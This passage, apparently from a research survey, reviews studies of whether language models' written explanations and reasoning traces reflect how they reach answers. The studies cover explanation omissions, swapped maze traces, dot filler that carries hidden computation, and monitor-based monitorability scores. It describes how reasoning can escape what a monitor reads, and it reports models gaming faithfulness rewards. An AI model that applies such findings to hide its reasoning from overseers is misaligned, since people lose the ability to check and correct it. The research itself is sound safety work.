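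They used two ways of choosing the words, a trained editor and random adjectives and adverbs. Between them, these found an insertion that changed the answer for 57% to 67% of items, depending on the dataset and the model. The share of all items with at least one such change that the explanation failed to mention was

- 31% to 37% on e-SNLI,
- 43% to 52% on ComVE, where the model picks which of two sentences defies common sense,
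- 49% to 59% on CoS-E.

These figures don't estimate how often explanations mislead in ordinary use. Atanasova and colleagues tried up to 32 insertions per item and counted the item if any of them worked, so a longer search would probably have found more. An inserted word may also change the answer by shifting the model's focus to other words, and leaving it out of the explanation is then less clearly a fault. They assumed that this is rare. They also read 800 explanations by hand to check for paraphrases of the inserted word and found none.

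In a second test, the researchers turned explanations back into inputs. One model had labelled a pair "neutral" because "Just because people are talking does not mean they are having a chat." When given "People are talking" and "They are having a chat" as a new pair, it answered "entailment". The answer changed for 8% to 10% of e-SNLI items and 23% to 40% of ComVE items, although the researchers could rebuild inputs for fewer than half of the e-SNLI items.

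Neither test favoured explaining before answering. On all three datasets, the insertion test found the fewest failures in the single network that answers first, but that design had the most failures on ComVE when researchers rebuilt the input. On CoS-E, the model that received its own explanation as input before answering omitted the decisive word most often, so letting the explanation influence the answer evidently didn't make the explanation mention the other influences.

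These models were the same size of T5 that had passed Wiegreffe and colleagues' tests. The two sets of results are compatible because an answer and its explanation can draw on broadly the same words while the explanation leaves out the one word that changed the answer. Later researchers have kept using the insertion test. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025), for example, applies it with 20 inserted adjectives or adverbs per item.

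### Explanations and spurious cues

Training a model on explanations might improve how it reaches its answers, even if the explanations don't report that process. A spurious cue is a feature that correlates with a label in the training data but is irrelevant to it. Ludan, Meng and colleagues (2023), in *Explanation-based Finetuning Makes Models More Robust to Spurious Cues*, planted such cues in training data. In one of their 1,000-example training sets, every input with one label was long and every input with the other was short. They fine-tuned GPT-3 either on labels alone or on human explanations followed by labels, then tested it on data without the planted pattern.

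| Dataset | Accuracy lost, labels only | Accuracy lost, explanation first |
|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 20.3 points | 4.9 points |
| CREAK (checking factual claims) | 15.1 | 6.0 |
| SBIC (offensive posts) | 11.2 | 4.7 |
| ComVE | 5.1 | 3.9 |

This is the best evidence that imitating annotators can change how a model decides. But some of the benefit did not depend on the explanations fitting the input. When Ludan and colleagues swapped explanations between items with the same label, accuracy on e-SNLI and CREAK was still 2.9 points higher than with labels alone, compared with 10.3 points higher with the proper explanations. They suggest that the extra text may distract the model from the cue. The swapped explanations may also have helped because they still came from items with the right label, which e-SNLI explanations nearly always reveal.

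On e-SNLI with one type of cue, fine-tuning on explanations helped only when the correlation between cue and label was above about 0.8. Without any planted cue, it lowered the largest model's accuracy by 1 to 4 points on three of the four datasets, and the smallest GPT-3 model lost 13 points on average. Explanations also reduced the cues' influence without eliminating it. On e-SNLI, the average correlation between the model's answers and the cue fell from 0.49 to 0.18. Annotators are unlikely to give sentence length as a reason for a label, so where the model still relied on length, its explanations probably didn't mention it. Ludan and colleagues state that they do not claim the human explanations make the model's own explanations faithful.

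Ross, Peters and Marasović (2022), in *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, found less favourable results. They trained six smaller models, with 140 to 774 million parameters, to answer first and then explain. They tested the models on items where following cues that already existed in the data gives the wrong answer. On sentence pairs, training with explanations made four of the six models more robust when training data was scarce. With more data, it tended to make most models less robust on some measures. The two T5 models gave mixed results throughout. On commonsense questions, the gains were mostly too small to distinguish from noise.

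The content of the explanations also affected performance. With 1,000 training pairs, explanations that matched their questions raised one model's accuracy on the hard items by 2.0 points, while shuffled explanations lowered it by 2.5, though the second figure is uncertain. On commonsense questions, explanations of why the right answer is correct helped the same model, but explanations of why the other options are wrong hurt it.

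The two studies differ in too many ways to attribute their disagreement to any single factor. Ludan and colleagues used a much larger model and far stronger cues, and put the explanation before the answer instead of after it. Order may matter a good deal, since an explanation that comes first can influence the answer directly, whereas explanations in Ross and colleagues' models could affect answers only by changing the parameters during training. Both studies found that larger models of the same family generally benefit more. *Machine Learning from Explanations* (2025) also reported that models trained with reasons did best on three datasets with spurious features.

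### Ordinary fine-tuning and chain of thought

By 2024, large models could write out their reasoning without learning from annotators. Developers now often use SFT as a short stage before reinforcement learning, with examples from other models. The older experiments still show what imitation can and can't guarantee, but there is also the question of how fine-tuning a model for a particular job affects its existing reasoning.

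Lobo, Agarwal and Lakkaraju (2024), in *On the Impact of Fine-Tuning on Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on medical exam questions, commonsense reading questions or school mathematics problems. The medical and commonsense examples contained only questions and answers. The mathematics examples included worked steps, because training on answers alone had not improved accuracy. They then prompted each model to reason in writing and adapted the tests of Lanham and colleagues. They either cut the reasoning off after 25%, 50% or 75% of its steps or replaced the remaining steps with filler, and counted how often the answer stayed the same.

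The Llama model kept its answer more often after training on the medical or commonsense questions, which means its answers depended less on its reasoning. The result held when the researchers varied how many parameters they trained. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 barely changed. GPT-4's answers already depended little on much of its reasoning, so that dependence had less room to fall. The average fall that Lobo and colleagues report therefore comes mainly from the small Llama model.

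Training on bare answers makes a model more likely to answer correctly without written reasoning, which could partly explain a fall in how much its answers depend on that reasoning. It can't be the whole explanation, because the GPT models also became more accurate without written reasoning on most datasets, yet their dependence on it hardly changed. The Llama model's written reasoning had often deteriorated. On one medical question, the fine-tuned model repeated in step after step that the patient's eye trouble was serious and needed immediate attention. Cutting such reasoning short doesn't change the answer, because the later steps add no information. Part of the measured fall in dependence may therefore have occurred because the model got worse at writing useful reasoning, rather than because it ignored good reasoning.

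The Llama model trained on mathematics kept more of its answers' dependence on the written reasoning than the versions trained on other subjects. The worked steps in the mathematics data may be the reason, but the experiment can't separate their effect from that of the subject.

Another approach is to fine-tune on explanations selected for their faithfulness. *On the Hardness of Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) tested several selection methods. On algebra and logic questions, some improved the measured faithfulness of GPT-3.5 but left Llama-3-8B-Instruct less faithful than a simpler baseline. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, fine-tuning made the reasoning more faithful, but accuracy fell by about 20%.

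## Training on corrupted or meaningless reasoning

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce its examples, whether or not their reasoning is sound. To find out what the reasoning contributes, researchers train one model on correct reasoning and another on reasoning that is wrong, irrelevant or empty, then compare how often each gets the right answer. A mild version of this test swapped human-written explanations between items with the same label. Later experiments corrupt the reasoning much more thoroughly.

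### Search traces from the wrong maze

*Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025) uses a task in which a program can check every line of the reasoning, or trace. The model gets a 30-by-30 grid with walls, a start and a goal, and has to write a path from the start to the goal. Before the path, it writes out a search by A*, a standard algorithm for finding shortest routes. A* keeps a list of cells to explore. It repeatedly removes the cell with the lowest total of steps so far plus estimated distance to the goal, and adds that cell's free neighbours to the list. The trace has a "create" line for each cell added to the list and a "close" line for each cell removed.

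The checker replays these lines in order and keeps its own copy of the list. It rejects a trace that enters a wall, jumps to a non-adjacent cell, closes a cell that was never on the list, or finds a path different from the one the model then gives.

The researchers trained a model with about 380 million parameters from scratch on 500,000 mazes with correct traces. A second model got the same mazes and correct paths, but each maze was paired with a trace from another maze. A third got the paths without traces. Wilson's algorithm, which makes mazes without loops, generated the training mazes. The test mazes came from five generators, and a path counted as correct if it legally reached the goal, even by a long route.

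| Test mazes | Paths only | Correct traces | Swapped traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson (as in training) | 10.0% | 79.9% | 83.3% |
| Kruskal (no loops) | 6.9% | 83.2% | 85.0% |
| Depth-first (no loops) | 0.0% | 54.0% | 52.6% |
| Drunkard's Walk (cave-like, with loops) | 0.1% | 0.0% | 11.7% |
| Random walls (with loops) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% |

The model trained on swapped traces never wrote a valid trace, but it did about as well as the model trained on correct traces, and better on the cave-like mazes. When the researchers trained on mazes with random walls instead, the swapped-trace model led by much more. It scored 89.1% against 56.2% on new mazes of the same kind, and 95.4% against 62.1% on the cave-like ones. It stayed ahead when they repeated the training from a different random starting point.

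This lead may come partly from the correct-trace model breaking down before it finishes. Across the five test sets, the checker found malformed text in 36% of the Wilson-trained correct-trace model's responses and 10% of its swapped counterpart's. Valmeekam and colleagues also note that models often kept writing until they hit the length limit without giving a solution. A trace that doesn't have to fit the maze is probably easier to finish.

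In a smaller experiment with 50,000 mazes, swapping only some of the traces lowered accuracy, but swapping all of them brought it back to the original level or above. A model trained only on irrelevant traces can learn to treat them all alike, which isn't possible with a mixture because the model can't predict whether a trace will be relevant.

The swapped model learned to give right answers without writing a single valid trace, though it may still use what it writes. The model trained on paths alone solved only 10% of the Wilson mazes, so learning to write traces evidently helped, even though they were the wrong ones. The extra tokens may let the network do more computation before it gives a path. Or learning to predict A* traces may have taught it something general about mazes that it can use without the trace. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to cut or edit the swapped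 model's traces and see whether its paths change. Under either explanation, a reader can't use the trace to learn about the maze the model is solving.

Even training on correct traces didn't guarantee that the model's trace and answer agreed. In 8% of the Wilson-trained model's responses, every search step was legal but the final path wasn't the one the search had found. In a separate test, the researchers trained on traces of up to 3,500 tokens and tested on mazes that needed 4,000 to 4,500. Accuracy fell to 16%, and only 52% of the correct paths followed a valid trace.

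Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that reasoning text doesn't have to mean anything to a reader, and they advise against relying on it to monitor models in safety-critical work. The model trained on swapped traces is limited evidence for that advice. It wrote irrelevant traces because its training examples contained only irrelevant traces, and most developers don't train on traces from the wrong problem.

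### Long chains of calculation

Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, ran a similar test on computer-generated word problems, with less favourable results for the swapped traces. In one problem, each salt marsh has three more manatees than each manatee has ilea (parts of the intestine), and the model must find the total number of organs in a salt marsh. The generator records which quantities each step should use, so a program can check both the arithmetic and the logic. They trained models with 124 million parameters on problems with up to 15 operations, then tested them on longer ones. A model that always answered zero would score about 15%.

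| Training traces | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| 10% shuffled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 83.9% | 60.1% |
| 30% shuffled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 43.5% | 27.8% |
| From other problems | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |

The 82% in the bottom row comes mostly from short problems. The swapped model solved nearly all problems with up to four operations, but only 30% of those with eleven. On problems longer than any in training, it did little better than always answering zero. This suggests that the model could do a few operations without a useful trace, but needed real intermediate results for a long chain.

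Light shuffling (10%) did no harm, although none of the shuffled traces passed the checker. The checker is strict, so a trace can fail it and still contain most of the numbers that the model needs. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about traces with no useful content.

The model trained on correct traces also wrote invalid ones. On the hardest problems, 31.6% of its correct answers followed a trace with an error. More than half of those traces had no mistakes in form or arithmetic and failed only because a step used the wrong quantities. Puduppully and colleagues say that their results don't mean chain of thought is unimportant, and that they did not measure whether the traces were faithful.

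### Content and structure in distilled traces

Developers often train a model on reasoning written by a stronger one, a practice called distillation. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, asked which features of that reasoning matter. They used 4,618 correct solutions by QwQ-32B-Preview, an open reasoning model, to train Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a general-purpose model of similar size. They then repeated the training with altered solutions, changing either the content of individual steps or which steps appeared and in what order. The table gives average accuracy on four sets of competition-style mathematics problems.

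| Training traces | Accuracy | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 66.3% | |
| **Content** | | |
| Traces that end in a wrong answer | 63.1% | 3.2 |
| Words such as "wait" and "but" removed | 63.0% | 3.3 |
| 50% of digits randomised | 64.2% | 2.1 |
| 70% of digits randomised | 62.0% | 4.3 |
| All digits randomised | 2.7% | 63.6 |
| **Structure** | | |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1% | 10.2 |
| All steps deleted, leaving the final write-up | 49.5% | 16.8 |
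| All steps replaced with steps from other problems | 44.5% | 21.8 |
| No training | 56.7% | 9.6 |

Some of the smaller differences are probably noise. For example, removing a fifth of words like "wait" lowered the score by 4.0 points, while removing half of them lowered it by 0.4.

The results of Li and colleagues support the claim that the model tolerates many errors in the content of individual steps, which is weaker than their conclusion that structure matters and content hardly does. When every digit in the training traces was random, accuracy fell far below that of the untrained model, perhaps because the model learned to write random digits in its answers too. With 70% of digits randomised, the traces still contained some correct arithmetic, and a trace that ends in a wrong answer may contain many correct steps.

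The structural changes also damaged the meaning of the text, because each step made sense by itself but no longer connected to the others. After training on shuffled steps, the model began more than 92% of its responses with a word like "Alternatively" or "Wait", before there was anything to reconsider. After training on steps from other problems, it would write "Case 2" without a "Case 1".

Replacing every step with steps from other problems resembles the swap in the maze experiment but had the opposite effect, leaving the model 12 points below its accuracy before training. The two experiments differ in too many ways to identify the cause. For example, a swapped A* trace was still a coherent search of some maze, whereas these traces mixed steps from different problems. The larger model could also solve many of the test problems before training, so bad examples could damage skills it already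 had.

Other work also suggests that the effect of errors depends on how many there are and how they are mixed. *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) reports that corrupting 5% to 20% of the steps in its training data didn't significantly lower the accuracy of Qwen3-4B. In *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026), however, replacing half of the training examples with ones that reached a wrong answer lowered scores by about 12 points for one style of reasoning and 13 for another. That paper suggests the mixture may give the model contradictory signals, which fits the maze experiment, where performance dipped when only some of the traces were swapped.

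### Dots in place of reasoning

The most extreme kind of meaningless trace is a row of dots or some other filler. Lanham and colleagues (2023) found that dots didn't help the model they tested. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) showed that the transformer design itself doesn't prevent dots from helping. They trained a small transformer, with four layers and 34 million parameters, on a puzzle called 3SUM. The model receives a list of short numbers and must determine whether any three of them add up to zero in every digit, ignoring carries. For 01, 10, 73 and 27, the answer is yes, because the first digits of the last three add up to 10, which counts as zero, and so do the second digits.

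On lists of twelve numbers, the model was right 66% of the time when it answered immediately, which is close to guessing, and 100% of the time when it could write dots first. A list of that length contains 220 possible triples, and a single layer of a transformer compares tokens only in pairs. Pfau and colleagues describe how dots could get around this:

1. In one layer, each dot adds up a different pair of numbers.
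2. In the next layer, each dot looks for a third number that brings its total to zero.
3. The answer token checks whether any dot has found one.

All of this happens inside the network, so the visible dots are the same whatever the answer. To test whether the model was using the dots to compute its answer, the researchers retrained only the final attention layer of a trained model to answer with fewer dots. Accuracy rose with the number of dots available.

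The method works because the computations at different dots can run in parallel. A word in ordinary reasoning can carry a result back to the early layers, but a dot can't, because it is the same token every time. Filler therefore lets a transformer do more work at each stage, but it can't support an ever-longer chain of steps that depend on one another. With any amount of filler, the transformer is still limited to problems that a fixed number of parallel stages can solve, a class known as TC⁰.

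Models had difficulty learning to use the dots. A model trained only on dots and answers did no better than one that answered immediately. Training succeeded when half of the examples had dots and the other half spelled out the sums of pairs, which showed the model a calculation that it could also do in parallel. When the steps in the written examples instead depended on earlier steps, as they usually do in human reasoning, eight of nine training runs failed to transfer to dots, and the model in the ninth hardly used them. Pfau and colleagues attribute the difficulty to dots not showing the network what to compute, and to most written reasoning demonstrating a kind of calculation that the network can't do with dots.

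Earlier researchers thought that language models of the time were unlikely to benefit from filler, but some later and larger models do, without special training. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) put filler between a question and its answer for two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. On questions such as "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?", dots or counting raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 54% to 72%. On small systems of equations, DeepSeek V3's accuracy rose from 31% to 61% and Kimi K2's from 18% to 36%. The gains were much smaller on some other tasks, and a third large model, Qwen 3 480B, barely benefited.

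Brauer and colleagues tested whether the models compute anything at the filler positions, since better accuracy alone doesn't prove that they do. They took pairs of questions with the same number to add but a different fact to recall. While the model worked on one question, they replaced what it had stored at the dots with what it had stored there for the other. The other question's answer rose from about 96th place to 11th in the model's ranking of possible answers, and the model gave that answer outright in 13% of cases. The dots were identical in both questions, so only the stored content could have caused the change.

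The dots are the clearest case of text that a model depends on but a reader can't use. Removing them makes the model less accurate, so its answers causally depend on them. Replacing them with a count or the alphabet makes little difference, so their meaning is largely irrelevant. A test that only deletes or shortens the reasoning could therefore find strong dependence on text that doesn't explain the answer. *State over Tokens* (2025) similarly distinguishes reasoning tokens, which carry a computation's state, from the reasoning text, which is those same tokens read as English.

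Hidden reasoning can sometimes be recovered. Brauer and colleagues used only the network's internal activity to recover the intermediate values for 82% to 94% of the questions that the models answered correctly. But they chose tasks where the intermediate value was a single number or name, which is much easier to recognise than a plan or an intention.

### What readers can follow and what trains well

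If training doesn't require correct reasoning steps, it may not require readable ones either. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, compared four kinds of reasoning for questions about overlapping events, such as where somebody worked while also employed at a certain university. The first was the long, wandering output of DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model. The second and third were GPT-4o-mini's summaries and explanations of that output. The fourth came from simple rules and had two statements, one naming the time relation and one quoting the relevant fact.

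The researchers fine-tuned small models on each kind and asked 100 people, 25 per kind, to rate examples on five-point scales.

| Reasoning | "I could follow each step" | Mental demand |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 output | 3.46 | 4.65 |
| Summary | 4.54 | 2.87 |
| Explanation | 4.28 | 2.92 |
| Rule-based | 4.84 | 2.31 |

Training on R1 output produced the most accurate model in all but one case, although people found that output the hardest to follow. The rule-based reasoning was the easiest to follow and produced the least accurate models. But the four kinds of reasoning also differ in length and detail, and R1's output shows far more working than a two-line note. The result shows that developers can't judge how useful a text is for training by how readable it is, but not that making the same reasoning clearer would make it less useful.

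The participants also rated the reasoning's "faithfulness", which the questionnaire defined as having no major gaps and agreeing with the facts in the passage. In Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, these ratings measure plausibility.

How closely a text resembles what the student model would write anyway also seems to matter. *Shape of Thought* (2025) found that fine-tuning on model-written reasoning, even when it ended in a wrong answer, could give higher accuracy than fine-tuning on human-written reasoning, and attributed this to the model-written text being closer to what the student would write.

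### Models that already have the skill

The maze result may not generalize, because it comes from small models trained from scratch on an artificial task. Experiments on larger pretrained models address this concern but have a different problem, which is that a model that already knows how to solve a task may do well whatever reasoning its training examples contain.

Valmeekam and colleagues repeated their experiment on Qwen3-8B, a pretrained model, with the traces written in English. Before fine-tuning, it solved 1.3% of the Wilson mazes. Training on swapped traces raised that to 98.0%, and training on paths alone to 99.7%. On the mazes from the depth-first generator, correct traces gave 99.3%, swapped traces 76.6% and paths alone 78.2%. On the cave-like mazes, swapped traces gave 38.1% and paths alone 61.5%. The researchers consider these results largely consistent with the first experiment.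 But the most striking result of that experiment was that irrelevant traces were much better than none, and here that advantage disappeared. The researchers suggest that the model may already have seen maze problems and only needed to learn the format of the answer.

Bhambri and colleagues also compared correct and incorrect reasoning in pretrained models, pairing both with the right final answer. The incorrect reasoning named the wrong type of question and quoted irrelevant facts.

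| Model and questions | Answers only | Correct reasoning | Incorrect reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, overlapping events | 60.3% | 52.9% | 63.9% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, overlapping events | 44.7% | 39.6% | 45.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, overlapping events | 82.9% | 82.0% | 79.3% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, web searches | 3.4% | 26.3% | 20.3% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, web searches | 33.4% | 33.7% | 28.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, short stories | 97.9% | 94.4% | 95.2% |
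| Llama-3.2-1B, short stories | 96.5% | 94.4% | 86.2% |

Training on incorrect reasoning did better than training on correct reasoning in three rows and worse in four. In five of the seven, training on answers alone did better than training on correct reasoning, so these models mostly didn't need written reasoning for the task. In one example, the 1-billion-parameter Llama model wrote that the relevant fact was a man's job at a Royal Air Force college, then correctly answered that he had worked at the History Museum of Armenia. The answer didn't follow from the stated reason, and the model probably took it straight from the passage. This is better evidence than the maze experiment that models don't always use the reasoning they write, but it comes from a task that was easy to answer directly.

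Bad examples may matter even less when reinforcement learning follows fine-tuning. In *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) planted realistic errors in solutions to school mathematics problems and fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter model on 361 versions of the data. They counted a problem as solved if either of two attempts was right. As the share of corrupted examples rose from zero to 100%, average accuracy after fine-tuning fell from 43.6% to 13.8%. Some of this fall is unrelated to the reasoning, because two of the three types of corruption also gave the wrong final answer. Reinforcement learning with GRPO, which rewarded only the final answer, then brought accuracy to about 60% regardless of which version the model had been fine-tuned on.

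Misra and colleagues also replaced the worked solutions with tiny examples that showed only the format, such as 655 + 115 = 26. After fine-tuning on eight of these false sums, followed by reinforcement learning, the model reached 69.3%. Starting from correct worked solutions gave 60.7%, and skipping fine-tuning gave 35.0%. Eight false sums can't teach mathematics, so the skill must have come from pretraining or from the reinforcement learning. Misra and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mainly teaches the form of the reasoning, but they tested only one small model on one set of easy problems.

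Reinforcement learning can make a model more accurate without improving its reasoning traces. When Valmeekam and colleagues applied GRPO to their swapped-trace model, its accuracy on Wilson mazes rose from 83.3% to 99.5%, but it still never wrote a valid trace. The accuracy of the model trained on correct traces for random-wall mazes also rose, from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the share of its correct paths that followed a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

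## Outcome-only reinforcement learning and reliance on the reasoning

Rewarding correct answers made the maze models more accurate without making their traces valid. It could still have made their answers depend more on the traces, because an answer can depend on a trace that is wrong. Yu and colleagues looked for this dependence in small general-purpose models. They trained the models on 40 kinds of puzzle, rewarding only the final answer, and scored the reasoning for causal dependence and sufficiency before and after training.

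### Two scores for a piece of reasoning

Their first score, Causal Importance of Reasoning, extends the truncation test of Lanham and colleagues. The researchers cut the reasoning off after each token and make the model answer at once. They record the probability it then gives to the answer it reached with the full text. Call this *p*ₖ after *k* tokens and *p*ₜ after the whole text. Then

causal importance = average over all cut points of JS(*p*ₖ, *p*ₜ)

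JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two probabilities are. For probabilities *x* and *y* with midpoint *m*,

JS(*x*, *y*) = ½ × [D(*x*, *m*) + D(*y*, *m*)]

D(*x*, *m*) = *x* ln(*x*/*m*) + (1 − *x*) ln((1 − *x*)/(1 − *m*))

It is zero when the two probabilities are equal and never more than about 0.69. Suppose a question has four options, and the final answer has a probability of 0.25, 0.25, 0.9 and 0.9 at four cut points, the last being the full text. The midpoint of 0.25 and 0.9 is 0.575, and the two D terms are 0.218 and 0.259, so each of the first two cuts contributes 0.238. The other two contribute nothing, and the average is about 0.12. Other patterns give other scores:

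| Probability of the final answer at four cut points | Causal importance |
|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0 |
| 0.25, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.06 |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.12 |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.9 | 0.18 |

The score therefore depends on when the model settles on its answer as well as on whether it needed the reasoning. A model that solves the problem in its first few lines and then checks its work scores lower than one that reaches the answer at the end, even if both would fail without the reasoning.

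The second score, Sufficiency of Reasoning, comes from the test described earlier. It is 1 if a second model reaches the same answer with and without the question, and 0 otherwise. That model was GPT-4o-mini, instructed to follow the text exactly and add no knowledge of its own. Replacing it with GPT-4.1-mini gave almost the same results.

### Results on 40 puzzles

The main experiment used Qwen2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters that could follow instructions but had no earlier training of this kind. The puzzles came from ReasoningGym, a collection of tasks whose answers a program can check, such as ciphers, small sudokus, geometry and matrix manipulation. The model was trained on 20,000 examples of each task.

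Causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and sufficiency fell on 17. On 18 tasks, causal importance ended below 0.1, so cutting the reasoning short made little difference to the answer. Final scores, especially for sufficiency, tended to be higher on tasks where the model already wrote useful reasoning before training.

Both scores rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. Sufficiency fell on 63% of the tasks with smaller gains, and the reasoning on such tasks often shrank to a restatement of the problem. For futoshiki, a number puzzle with inequality signs, the trained model wrote only that the player needs to find the right number for each cell. Another small model, Llama-3.2-3B, ended up writing "reasoning process here", a placeholder copied from the prompt.

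Yu and colleagues suspected that models were learning many of these tasks without relying on the reasoning. To check, they trained the model again with the same rewards but made it answer immediately. On tasks where both scores had ended below 0.15, the model that answered immediately scored about 5 points higher on average than the one that reasoned. On the other tasks, it scored 18 points lower. We would expect this from the earlier example with two routes to an answer.

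The pattern varied with the model and the task. The 1.5-billion-parameter model ended with low scores on most tasks. The 7-billion-parameter model ended with high sufficiency on more tasks, though causal importance was still close to zero on some. On the hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition questions, accuracy rose from 11% to 56%, causal importance from 0.23 to 0.51 and sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42. This 45-point gain in accuracy shows that 50 points is not a sharp boundary.

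### A short stage of fine-tuning first

Reinforcement learning can strengthen only the kinds of text that a model sometimes writes, so it can't reward worked solutions if the model never writes any. For eight tasks on which both scores had ended near zero, Yu and colleagues therefore first fine-tuned the model on the reasoning, but not the final answers, from a few solutions by o3-mini, a stronger OpenAI model. They then ran reinforcement learning as before. The table gives approximate final scores.

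| Solutions used for fine-tuning | Causal importance | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18 to 0.28 | 0.45 to 0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Final accuracy was about 30% without the fine-tuning and between 50% and 63% with the larger sets of solutions. The model also began to write out the matrix after each operation instead of announcing that it would carry the operation out.

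A model can't learn much about a puzzle from a handful of solutions, so they probably worked by showing it what useful reasoning looks like. Both scores kept rising during reinforcement learning, which suggests that rewarding correct answers favours such reasoning once the model starts writing it.

### Adding the scores to the reward

The researchers also tried doing without the expert solutions by rewarding the two properties directly:

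reward = correctness + weight × (causal importance or sufficiency)

With a weight of 1, the chosen score rose, the other score generally rose with it, and accuracy stayed about the same as with the ordinary reward. A model could raise its sufficiency score by copying the question into its reasoning, so Yu and colleagues also used a stricter version that first deletes any restatement of the question. The stricter score also improved.

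The experiment shows that developers can train for causal importance and sufficiency without losing accuracy, but higher scores on these properties did not always mean better reasoning. One puzzle was to find the minimum number of swaps that would make a string of ones and zeros alternate. The model rewarded for causal importance wrote out two long lists of invented numbers and answered 557. The model rewarded for sufficiency concluded that the minimum was −1. A reader could recover either answer from the text, but neither text contains a valid solution. A model can also raise its causal importance just by delaying its answer, as the last two rows of the earlier table of probabilities show.

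### When monitorability improves

Earlier researchers had noticed that reasoning sometimes becomes more informative early in outcome-only training, although the reward doesn't depend on how informative it is. To find out when this happens, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, trained two small models that already wrote long reasoning, Qwen3-4B and a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek R1. They rewarded correct answers and gave a small bonus for using the right format.

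Their main measure uses hints that point to a wrong answer. A second model, the monitor, reads the reasoning and judges whether the hint influenced the answer. The score is roughly the share of hint-driven answers that the monitor catches, multiplied by the share of other answers that it correctly clears. If it catches 70% and clears 90%, the score is 0.63. The score mainly measures disclosure, because the monitor's instructions require the reasoning to mention the hint explicitly.

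The table shows gains averaged over both models and three areas of testing.

| Training data | Best gain in steps 0–300 | Further gain in steps 300–800 |
|---|---|---|
| All four kinds | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| All except instruction following | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Instruction following | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| Code | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Mathematics | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

Most of the improvement came early. The first column somewhat exaggerates this early improvement because it shows the best score in the first 300 steps, and the best of several noisy scores will usually beat the starting one. But Qwen3-4B scored slightly worse on science and much worse on code after training on science questions.

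Instruction-following data, in which a program checks whether a response obeys constraints, helped most consistently. It also helped when it came last. After 600 steps on the other three kinds of data and 600 more on instruction-following, the two models peaked at 0.64 and 0.57, compared with 0.54 and 0.42 for models trained without instruction data. The models trained with it had 400 more steps in total, but late training on other data added so little that the extra steps probably don't explain the difference.

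Greater ability did not explain the gains in monitorability either, since accuracy and monitorability rose together in some areas but moved in opposite directions in others. Allowing longer responses during mathematics training slightly improved accuracy but lowered average monitorability from 0.36 to 0.29. Monitorability was 0.21 after training on problems the model rarely solved, compared with 0.39 after training on problems it usually solved. Xiong and colleagues suggest that correct answers to the hard problems were too rare for the model to develop consistent patterns during training.

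Xiong and colleagues attribute the gains to two changes inside the models. First, training made the output more predictable, and a narrower range of reasoning may be easier to monitor. On medical questions, the correlation between the smaller model's monitorability and the unpredictability of its output was −0.82. Second, versions of the models with higher monitorability gave more attention weight to the prompt when generating both the reasoning and the answer, and less to the reasoning when generating the answer. A model that draws heavily on the prompt may be more likely to mention a hint it finds there, even if its reasoning has little to do with its answer. They warn that this could give a false sense of monitorability.

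Attention is weak evidence of what causes an answer, however, and a more direct test gave partly conflicting results. The researchers altered the conclusion of reasoning written by a larger model and checked whether the tested model's answer changed to match. Versions of Qwen3-4B with higher monitorability also tended to follow the altered reasoning more closely, so disclosure and dependence may have increased together in that model. For the smaller model, the relationship varied between tasks.

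### Reasoning that contradicts the answer

The written reasoning can also support one answer while the model gives another. Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, tracked this while using GRPO to train Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a vision-language model, on questions about counting and spatial relations. The model was rewarded for correct answers in the right format. Another model then judged whether the conclusion of the reasoning matched the final answer. Zhao and colleagues call this match faithfulness, but note that it doesn't show how the model reached its answer. Reasoning that contradicts the answer can't fully explain it, but even when the two agree, the model may not have used the reasoning to reach the answer.

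Accuracy rose during training, but the share of responses whose reasoning was both correct and consistent with the answer generally fell. The size of this decline is uncertain because results varied widely between runs that differed only in their random starting conditions, sometimes more than between runs with different training data.

These tasks gave the models little incentive to use their reasoning, because a model that can read the answer off the image can earn the reward whether or not its reasoning supports that answer. Zhao and colleagues also tested five published models that other teams had trained by reinforcement learning from the same starting model. Suppressing the reasoning changed accuracy by less than 2.5 points in 23 of 25 combinations of model and test. In the other two, accuracy rose by 5 and 6 points.

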